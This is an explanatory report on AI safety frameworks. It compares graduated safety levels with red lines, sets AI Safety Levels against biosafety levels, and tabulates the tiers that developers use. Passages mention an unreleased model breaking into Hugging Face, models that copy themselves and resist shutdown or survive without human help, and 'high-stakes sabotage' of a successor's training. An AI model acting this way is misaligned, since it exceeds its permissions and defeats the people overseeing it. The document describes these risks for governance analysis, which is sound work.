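# Graduated safety levels and single red lines in conditional AI governance

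## What are safety levels, and what is a red line?

Safety levels and red lines are two kinds of rules for AI systems that may become dangerous. A safety level is one step on a ladder, an ordered set of levels in which each higher level of danger requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against model theft. A developer whose system reaches a higher level can continue its work after strengthening these safeguards. A red line is a single limit that a system must not cross, or at which activity must stop, whatever safeguards are in place.

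Safety levels and red lines are both conditional commitments, or "if-then commitments": promises made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs the time. Without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

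Most large developers now have a safety framework, which is a published policy on dangerous capabilities. They have one because sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish a framework when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A few companies had published theirs earlier, beginning in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, counted twelve by December 2025.

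### Condition, test and response

Every conditional commitment has a condition, a test and a response, and each can fail separately.

In most frameworks, the condition is a capability threshold, a description of something dangerous a model can do, which the developer uses to decide the model's level. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In its notes, it suggests a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Company wording is usually looser. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, refers to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the threshold itself doesn't quantify "significantly".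 Precision also has a drawback. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract risk that motivated it.

The developer uses the test to find out whether the condition holds. Ideally, evaluators would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but more often they ask the model written questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well would not necessarily make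 a good one. Anthropic (2026) reported that its own models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high.

The response is what the developer must then do. In the Carnegie Endowment's example about weapons advice, the developer must ensure that users reliably fail to get the advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The weights need protection because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Ladders and red lines can share a condition and a test, but they differ in the response.

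### One model under both designs

Suppose a company is developing a model called Alder. On a Tuesday, its evaluators find that Alder can guide a novice, someone with a basic scientific education but no specialist training, through making a known pathogen. Alder had fallen short of that ability in every test up to Monday.

Under a ladder, the company had the lower level's duties on Monday. It had to train Alder to refuse harmful requests, keep ordinary security around the weights, and continue testing the model thoroughly enough to bring out its full ability. Many ladders also have a buffer, so the response begins when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Under such a ladder, the company should already have been building the next level's filters and tightening its security on Monday. If the ladder had no buffer, the company could wait for the result, but it would then probably lack the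 protections on the day it needed them.

On Tuesday Alder moves up a level. The company may not offer it to the public until the stronger filters work, and may keep the weights only behind the stronger security. It cannot publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals. If the new safeguards are ready, the company switches them on, records its reasons and continues with little disruption. If they are not, it has to wait, and under the Carnegie Endowment's version it should not even store a model like this until it can protect it. Once the protections exist, the company can start training Alder's successor.

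If the ladder were replaced with a rule that no model may have this ability, the company would have to stop developing Alder on Tuesday and could not release it. A better filter would make no difference, because the rule concerns what Alder can do, not who can reach it. Removing the knowledge from the model might bring Alder back under the line, if the company could show that the removal had worked. Whether the company must also destroy the weights depends on how the rule is written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, lists this as one of the differences between company frameworks: some go as far as deletion, while others only pause development.

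It is less clear what the red line required on Monday. If it applies only once the forbidden thing is discovered, it required little beyond testing, and by Tuesday the forbidden thing already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's highest threshold on these grounds, because the halt begins only once a model has passed it, so the company could hold a critically dangerous model for some time before noticing.

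Supporters of red lines therefore tend to ask developers for evidence of safety before anyone finds a problem. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings of AI scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, holds that developers should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Applied to Alder, this means the company should have made a persuasive case to someone before Tuesday, and the finding shows that the case was wrong. The requirement is very hard to meet. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for such proof but concedes that the developers of many current language models probably could not provide it. A regulator that applied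 the requirement literally might have stopped Alder long before anyone found anything.

### Three meanings of "red line"

So far "red line" has meant a ban on a capability. People also use the phrase for a ban on a behaviour or use, and for a limit on tolerable risk. Alder's position on Tuesday differs under each meaning.

A ban on a capability forbids a model from having an ability at all. Alder breaks it even if the model sits on a disconnected server and refuses every question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this idea to arms control, specifically the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited because managing them is not enough.

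A ban on a behaviour or use forbids certain acts but not the ability to perform them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes limits on what people may do with a system, such as certain kinds of video surveillance, from limits on what the system itself may do, whoever asks. The OECD site's article gives an example close to Alder, in which a system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, including requests from users who try to trick it. If Alder's refusals hold up, it has not crossed that line on Tuesday, because good safeguards are how a developer complies with such a ban. But the World Economic Forum admits that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define clearly, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

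Governments have so far preferred to regulate what people do with AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

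A limit on tolerable risk forbids too much residual risk, the risk that remains after the required safeguards are in place, rather than an ability or a particular act. The Seoul commitments take this form, with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Alder breaches such a limit only if the company's protections are too weak for what the model can do. The OECD site's article counts the Seoul thresholds among existing red lines, which stretches the term considerably. If better safeguards can bring a model back within the limit, the limit works like one of a series of graduated safety levels.

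Anthropic once used the phrase "red line" for what was openly one level in a graduated system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier version of the company's policy that listed "red line" capabilities, abilities too dangerous for the safeguards then in force. Anthropic promised to respond to them with a new and stricter set of safeguards. The label is therefore a poor guide to how a rule works. If a rule lets work resume once the developer's safeguards improve, it is not a red line in the strict sense.

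### Conditional and terminal halts

Ladders can also contain stops, and this is where they are easiest to confuse with single red lines. A stop can be a conditional halt or a terminal halt, and the two look identical on the first day because Alder's training stops in both cases. A conditional halt ends once stated safeguards exist, so Alder's own engineers can end it by finishing that work. A terminal halt sits at the top of the ladder, and Alder cannot lift it by adding safeguards of its own choosing. Training can restart only if the rule changes.

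OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open unprecedented new routes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI halts further development at Critical until its safeguards and security controls meet a Critical standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* considers this a weak condition because the company has to specify the safeguards but does not have to prove that they are sufficient.

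On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing and slowing work on its Astra model because the company could not rule out that the model met this threshold, Critical ability in cyberattack. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it, and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

Meta's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, stops development of a model that has reached the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated". A Meta engineer who found a mitigation could therefore argue for resuming development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the framework sound more final, because it gives the response to the Critical level as "stop development" and doesn't mention resuming.

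### The choices that define a policy

Most policies combine the two designs. All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* prescribe safeguards for deployment, nine also state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Such a document is better described by five choices than by the label "ladder" or "red line".

Frameworks differ most visibly in their number of levels. Amazon's has one threshold for each kind of danger, OpenAI's has two, and the Emirati company G42 lists four levels. A framework with a single threshold can still be a ladder rather than a red line. Amazon's is a one-step ladder because the company responds at the threshold by withholding public release until it has suitable mitigations.

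The Frontier Model Forum compares several things a safety level could measure. Developers can easily count computing power, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger, since a small model may have a harmful ability that a large one lacks. An estimate of risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, comes closest to what people care about, but hardly anyone can produce a reliable one for frontier AI. Capability falls between these two measures and is the most common choice. Under some frameworks, developers instead start from outcomes they consider intolerable and test whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them.

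A policy also has to cover models that fall between levels, where one set of safeguards is no longer enough but the next isn't clearly needed. How it does so depends on how often the developer tests, how wide a buffer it leaves and whether it adds protections early. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations before a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

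Some systems of safety levels have no defined top level. Anthropic calls its sets of required safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It wrote ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. A developer can move up through such levels for years without having said what, if anything, would make it stop permanently.

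The last choice is who may change the policy, and it affects all the others. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, and the Seoul commitments allow signatories to alter their approach if they explain the change publicly. The Carnegie Endowment also discusses escape clauses, which let a developer abandon its commitments if a rival that does not share them is close to building more capable models. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's old policy tied required mitigations to capability levels and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take alone from a more ambitious set it recommended for the whole industry. It needed no outside permission to do this. If a legislature put the same levels into a statute, it would hold the power to change them instead of the developer.

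## What did AI safety levels copy from biosafety levels?

Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from biosafety levels in 2023. By then, biologists had worked with biosafety levels for about four decades and had run into several problems that a four-step scale could not solve.

### How biologists came to have four levels

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus would be harmless. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. They also postponed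 a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no containment then available seemed good enough. The original system of graduated containment therefore included a halt at the highest level of risk, but the halt was conditional, since the scientists had not ruled out the work permanently.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued its first recombinant DNA guidelines in 1976. They described four grades of physical containment, P1 to P4, and prohibited several kinds of experiment. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH relaxed the rules. By the early 1980s, researchers could do the formerly prohibited work with special approval. In 1984, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control published a manual that applied four similar grades, called biosafety levels (BSL), to microbiology in general.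 Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Agents | What the laboratory adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Basic hygiene, a sink, open benches | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| BSL-2 | Cause disease of moderate severity | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air | *Salmonella* |
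| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all open work, double doors, air that flows inward | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, a shower on the way out | Marburg virus |

A biosafety level describes a room and the way people work in it, although the table makes it look as if every organism has one. Organisms have a risk group, also numbered 1 to 4, which depends on how severe the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The two numbers often match, but not always. The NIH guidelines put HIV in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at BSL-2, because that work gives the virus little chance to infect anyone. Growing HIV in large, concentrated volumes requires BSL-3.

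### The ladder of September 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It borrowed from biosafety the basic principle that more dangerous objects call for better precautions. Its stated goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. The policy covered only catastrophes caused directly by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

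ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018, and required nothing. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous ability. Such a model might supply some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level and thought other leading models of the time belonged there too. The duties were mostly things Anthropic already did: training the model to refuse harmful requests, publishing a description of each model, and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves.

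A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for the second condition with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours each. A model met this condition if it passed half the tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Refusals did not help a model stay below ASL-3, because the definition included anything the model could do after further training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and someone who stole the model could remove its refusals for less than that.

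At ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal a model's weights, and expensive for states to do so. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe and had failed.

The policy's summary table listed no capabilities or safeguards for ASL-4. In that entry, Anthropic promised to define the level's capabilities and warning signs before it first trained an ASL-3 model, meaning before it continued training past a positive result on the ASL-3 tests. It would define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. The table's entry for ASL-5 and above was an ellipsis. Anthropic guessed that at ASL-4, AI might have become the main source of national security risk in some field, or a model might be able to keep itself running in the real world unless people made a focused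 effort to stop it.

The promise depended on noticing in time that a model had reached a new level, so the policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed the trigger could then grow fourfold before the next test and still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The calculation assumes that someone can estimate how much compute would make a model dangerous. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain it had not designed its tests to guarantee the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with the techniques it had.

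By the time Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had loosened the promise to a commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds at each upgrade. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

### Where the copy differs from the original

Anthropic noted that the highest biosafety levels contain pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built, and it compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". A virologist also arranges the suit laboratory before a sample of Marburg virus arrives, whereas an AI developer discovers a model's level by testing it, when at least a partly trained version is already on the company's computers.

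Biosafety levels also classify kinds of work that go on side by side, and a laboratory that studies tuberculosis does not expect to move on to Marburg virus in two years. AI safety levels serve partly as a forecast, because a frontier developer expects its next model to rank higher than its last. A model can in principle also move down. Anthropic's policy allowed a drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defenses improved, though not merely because a competitor had released something equally dangerous.

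Laboratories also answer to outsiders. Under current American rules, as NIH (2026) summarizes them, an institution that receives NIH funding for recombinant DNA work must register a biosafety committee with the agency and report serious accidents within thirty days. It must immediately report even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Members of the public can obtain these reports under freedom of information law. A private laboratory without NIH funding may be exempt from these duties, but the Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, whoever funds the work.

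Anthropic's first policy relied on people inside the company. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. Outside specialists helped design some tests, but external audits appeared only in the sketch of what ASL-4 might require. To its credit, Anthropic found and published several of its own lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late, but this disclosure was voluntary.

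The most important difference for choosing between graduated levels and red lines is at the top of the scale. Biosafety levels end at BSL-4, so when biologists meet something that BSL-4 cannot safely contain, they must decide whether to do the work at all. Anthropic expected levels beyond ASL-4 and declined to say how many. A developer using a scale with no fixed top can add another level instead of deciding whether to proceed.

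### What biologists did when the levels were not enough

The mildest remedy was to add requirements between two levels. Researchers call a BSL-2 room where people follow some BSL-3 practices "BSL-2 plus". The NIH guidelines include an enhanced BSL-3 for certain influenza viruses, with extra rules on containment, training and health monitoring. In 2011 two teams working in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The following year, Canada's public health agency decided that such viruses belonged at its highest level, so Canada and the United States placed the same agent at different levels even though their scales were nearly the same.

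These experiments began a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Critics considered the laboratory's biosafety level irrelevant, because a pandemic virus that escaped even once could kill millions of people. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was conditional. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review process that officials considered adequate, and research could then go ahead case by case.

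For mirror bacteria, scientists proposed a red line rather than a BSL-5. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life shares one handedness for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could probably not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism, even with built-in biological containment, unless compelling new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Of all the hazards in biology, this one most resembles those that Anthropic's undefined upper levels would cover, because it does not exist yet and its makers would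 learn its properties by making it.

American policy has since moved toward prohibition. A May 2025 executive order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, which took them more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. It bars federal money for any experiment that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

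Better containment does not exempt a project from this rule. A researcher whose proposal comes near the line must submit a plan to an independent review body showing how the experiment will avoid the forbidden outcomes. Under the policy, a plan for doing the dangerous work safely does not qualify. A scientist who finds during a project that it may have crossed the line must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

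The line is less firm than this suggests. Under another footnote, reviewers are to weigh the possible medical benefits of research against its harms, a judgment that a strict ban would remove. The policy controls only federal funding and acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the reaction among scientists, reports that no government has yet banned mirror life by law and that researchers disagree about whether to do so. It quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of high-risk research, as saying that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. About forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold when the policy came out, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping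 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps such projects paused until the agency has its own rules for applying the policy.

### Why the WHO manual dropped fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) had dropped the four levels from its guidance three years before Anthropic adopted the idea. Earlier editions of its manual sorted organisms into risk groups and laboratories into levels. According to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), this led people to believe that an organism's risk group directly determined the level of laboratory it needed. The actual risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how well they do it. A sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus endangers nobody until someone comes into contact with the blood. Most of the recent laboratory infections had come from human factors, such as poor training or misused protective equipment,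 rather than failures of engineered barriers.

Under the fourth edition, each laboratory estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be. Core requirements, such as good technique and trained staff, apply everywhere and are enough for most diagnostic work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the laboratory adds heightened control measures for the particular problem, such as a cabinet that captures airborne droplets. Maximum containment measures are for the rare work that could have catastrophic consequences.

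The manual's examples show how widely the risk from one organism can vary. For an agent that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment, running a genetic test on a killed sample carries a very low risk, and core requirements are enough. Growing the live agent on plates to see which antibiotics work carries a medium risk, which respirators can reduce to low. Growing more than ten liters of it to infect animals through the air carries a high risk, which cabinets and respirators reduce only to medium. If the agent has been eradicated worldwide, the risk is very high, and maximum containment reduces it only to medium. In that case, the manual leaves open whether anyone should do the work at all.

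Cost was another reason for the change. A fixed level requires a full set of measures, so a clinic in a poor country may have to pay for a sophisticated room when one piece of equipment would deal with the danger. WHO gives the example of COVID-19, where people ran rapid tests outside laboratories while scientists who isolated the live virus used heightened measures. The United States has kept its levels, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on a draft to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, especially for genetically modified organisms.

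AI developers copied the part of biosafety that WHO had found most misleading and was trying to end, the use of a single number for both the hazard and the precautions. A footnote in Anthropic's first policy said that an ASL was primarily a set of safeguards, like a BSL, but that it was convenient to call a model "an ASL-3 model" as well. WHO's objection is reasonable for deployment, because the same model poses different risks when twenty vetted researchers use it and when anyone can. The policy made an exception for vetted users for this reason.

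Anthropic's approach is easier to defend when it is applied to the security of the weights. Someone who steals the weights can get around the model's refusals, so the model's capabilities are a fair guide to how well the company must guard them.

WHO's method would also be harder to apply to AI than to microbes. A laboratory can often look up an organism's infectious dose, routes of transmission and available treatments, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable for a new model. Anthropic has nevertheless moved toward WHO's method. Its February 2026 rewrite introduced regular Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards in force combine into an overall level of risk. WHO lets each laboratory decide how much risk is acceptable, but only within national regulations, which inspectors can enforce. Without such regulations, a developer using the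 method would set its own limit and check its own compliance.

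## How many tiers do AI companies use, and why did the numbers change?

Most AI companies use between one and five levels, but the number depends on what one counts. A company usually sets separate levels for each danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and some companies also number their safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains seven capability thresholds, but a model that keeps improving at cyberattacks reaches only one of them. The table therefore counts the levels for a single danger.

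| Developer | Text and date | Levels | What they measure | What the top level requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, May 2026 | One for most dangers | Capability | For automated AI research, work toward the company's own published safety goals |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 (rewrite under way) | Two: High and Critical | Capability | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
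| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Three numbered tiers | Capability | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | One to three, depending on the danger | Capability | A safety case before release or risky internal use, and very strong security |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 (replaced) | Three: Moderate, High and Critical | Whether a model would enable a specific catastrophe | Stop development |
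| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Four: Low, Medium, High and Critical | Capability | The strongest security and safeguards, and a pause if they are not enough |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | One | Capability | No public release without suitable safeguards |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | One limit per test | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Meet the limit before release |
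| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, February 2025 | Five scores | Risk, from capability, use and autonomy | A detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | Four | Strength of safeguards, matched to capability | Maximum security and deployment safeguards |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, July 2024 | One, after a score on a coding benchmark triggers full testing | Capability | Safeguards, and a halt if the tests are not ready |
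| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, July 2025 | Two lines: yellow and red | Capability and risk | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Meta has since replaced its framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so other companies in the table may also have newer versions than the 2024 and 2025 ones.

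A policy with more levels is not necessarily stricter. Microsoft has four levels but adds special safeguards only at High and Critical, so it has two thresholds that trigger them, the same number as OpenAI. NVIDIA uses its five scores mostly to decide who has to approve a model. Engineers document the results for low scores, and a committee has to sign off on the highest. xAI has no capability levels. Its main test for weapons risks is whether a model with its safeguards on answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions.

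The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, set two thresholds that create three risk zones. The lower threshold, a yellow line, gives early warning of a danger. The higher one, a red line, marks a risk they consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model.

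### OpenAI went from four levels to two

OpenAI published a trial version of its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The company scored each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if they were High or lower.

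Medium was therefore the highest rating a model could have and still be released, but OpenAI took on no new duties when a model rose from Low to Medium. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for both persuasion and CBRN weapons and released it under the ordinary rules.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work." *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, ties the remaining levels, High and Critical, to specific commitments. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

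Another change in the same version probably made the lower levels easier to drop. In 2023, good safeguards lowered a model's score, so OpenAI could bring a High model down to Medium by adding filters, and it needed a lower level to assign to that model. Under version 2, the level describes only what the model can do, so a High model remains High however good its filters are. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient.

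OpenAI also shortened the list of dangers that have levels. A danger must now meet five criteria to be on the list, one of which is that evaluators can measure it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved other dangers to a set of "research categories," which have no High or Critical threshold. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to carry out long tasks alone, and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The number of combinations of danger and level fell from sixteen in the 2023 version to six in version 2.

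Requiring levels to be measurable keeps the remaining ones usable, but it leaves some serious dangers with no levels. OpenAI considered its account of how a self-copying model might cause harm too immature for a threshold, and planned to create one if the research advanced far enough.

Version 2 also left its top tier, Critical, incomplete. OpenAI listed the kinds of safeguards a High model would need, but for Critical it promised only to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. It expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

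OpenAI did not finish that update before one of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The announcement came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described a framework that mostly dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cyberattack under the old text.

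OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, but it has published parts of what might go into one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. The next version may therefore tie more duties to a model's stage, not only its capability level, but OpenAI has not announced how many levels it will have.

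OpenAI has restored a low level in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework has three tiers for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyberattack and biological weapons, Tier 2 and Tier 3 are defined much like High and Critical, often in the same words. Tier 1 covers the models below them. In biology, a Tier 1 model offers little that a search engine does not, or gives minor help to experts.

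No tier in this document has its own list of safeguards. OpenAI decides whether to release a model by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so putting a model in Tier 1 adds no duty. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI therefore has two scales that differ in their number of levels and in what they mean by "severe".

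### Anthropic stopped specifying distant levels

The first version of Anthropic's policy used a single number for both the danger a model posed and the precautions against it. After a year, Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and in October 2024 it separated the two in version 2.0. Capability Thresholds described what a model could do, the ASL-3 Security Standard described how to protect the weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard described how to prevent misuse. Anthropic could then strengthen its security in response to one danger without also changing its filters for users.

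Anthropic's policy had the most tiers after version 2.1, in March 2025. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

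Anthropic removed much of this structure in version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond the abilities of current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 standards, explaining that specifying safeguards for more advanced levels was "overly rigid." This removed little detail, since Anthropic had never clearly defined those standards, but outsiders no longer have a named level whose requirements they can ask the company to specify.

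Anthropic keeps ASL-3 as a minimum, promising at least these protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now lists protection against theft by states, which the old policy called ASL-4 security, among its recommendations for the whole industry. The new policy also drops the company's implied promise to pause.

Anthropic also said it changed the structure because the old policy gave it a motive to conclude that its models had not reached a higher threshold, since reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any tiered system has this weakness if developers test their own models and the upper tiers are far more expensive to meet than the lower ones. But this is at least as good a reason to have someone else do the testing as it is to remove the expensive tiers.

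Anthropic also changed the dangers on the list. It divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and added "high-stakes sabotage," the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could tamper with the training or use of its successors. At this threshold, Anthropic promises to disclose the model's capabilities and how it monitors them, whereas ASL-3 required protective measures.

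### How two AI research thresholds became one

Version 3.0 also merged the two thresholds for AI research. A model now reaches the single threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had already used this test for the upper threshold, so the merger in effect removed the lower one.

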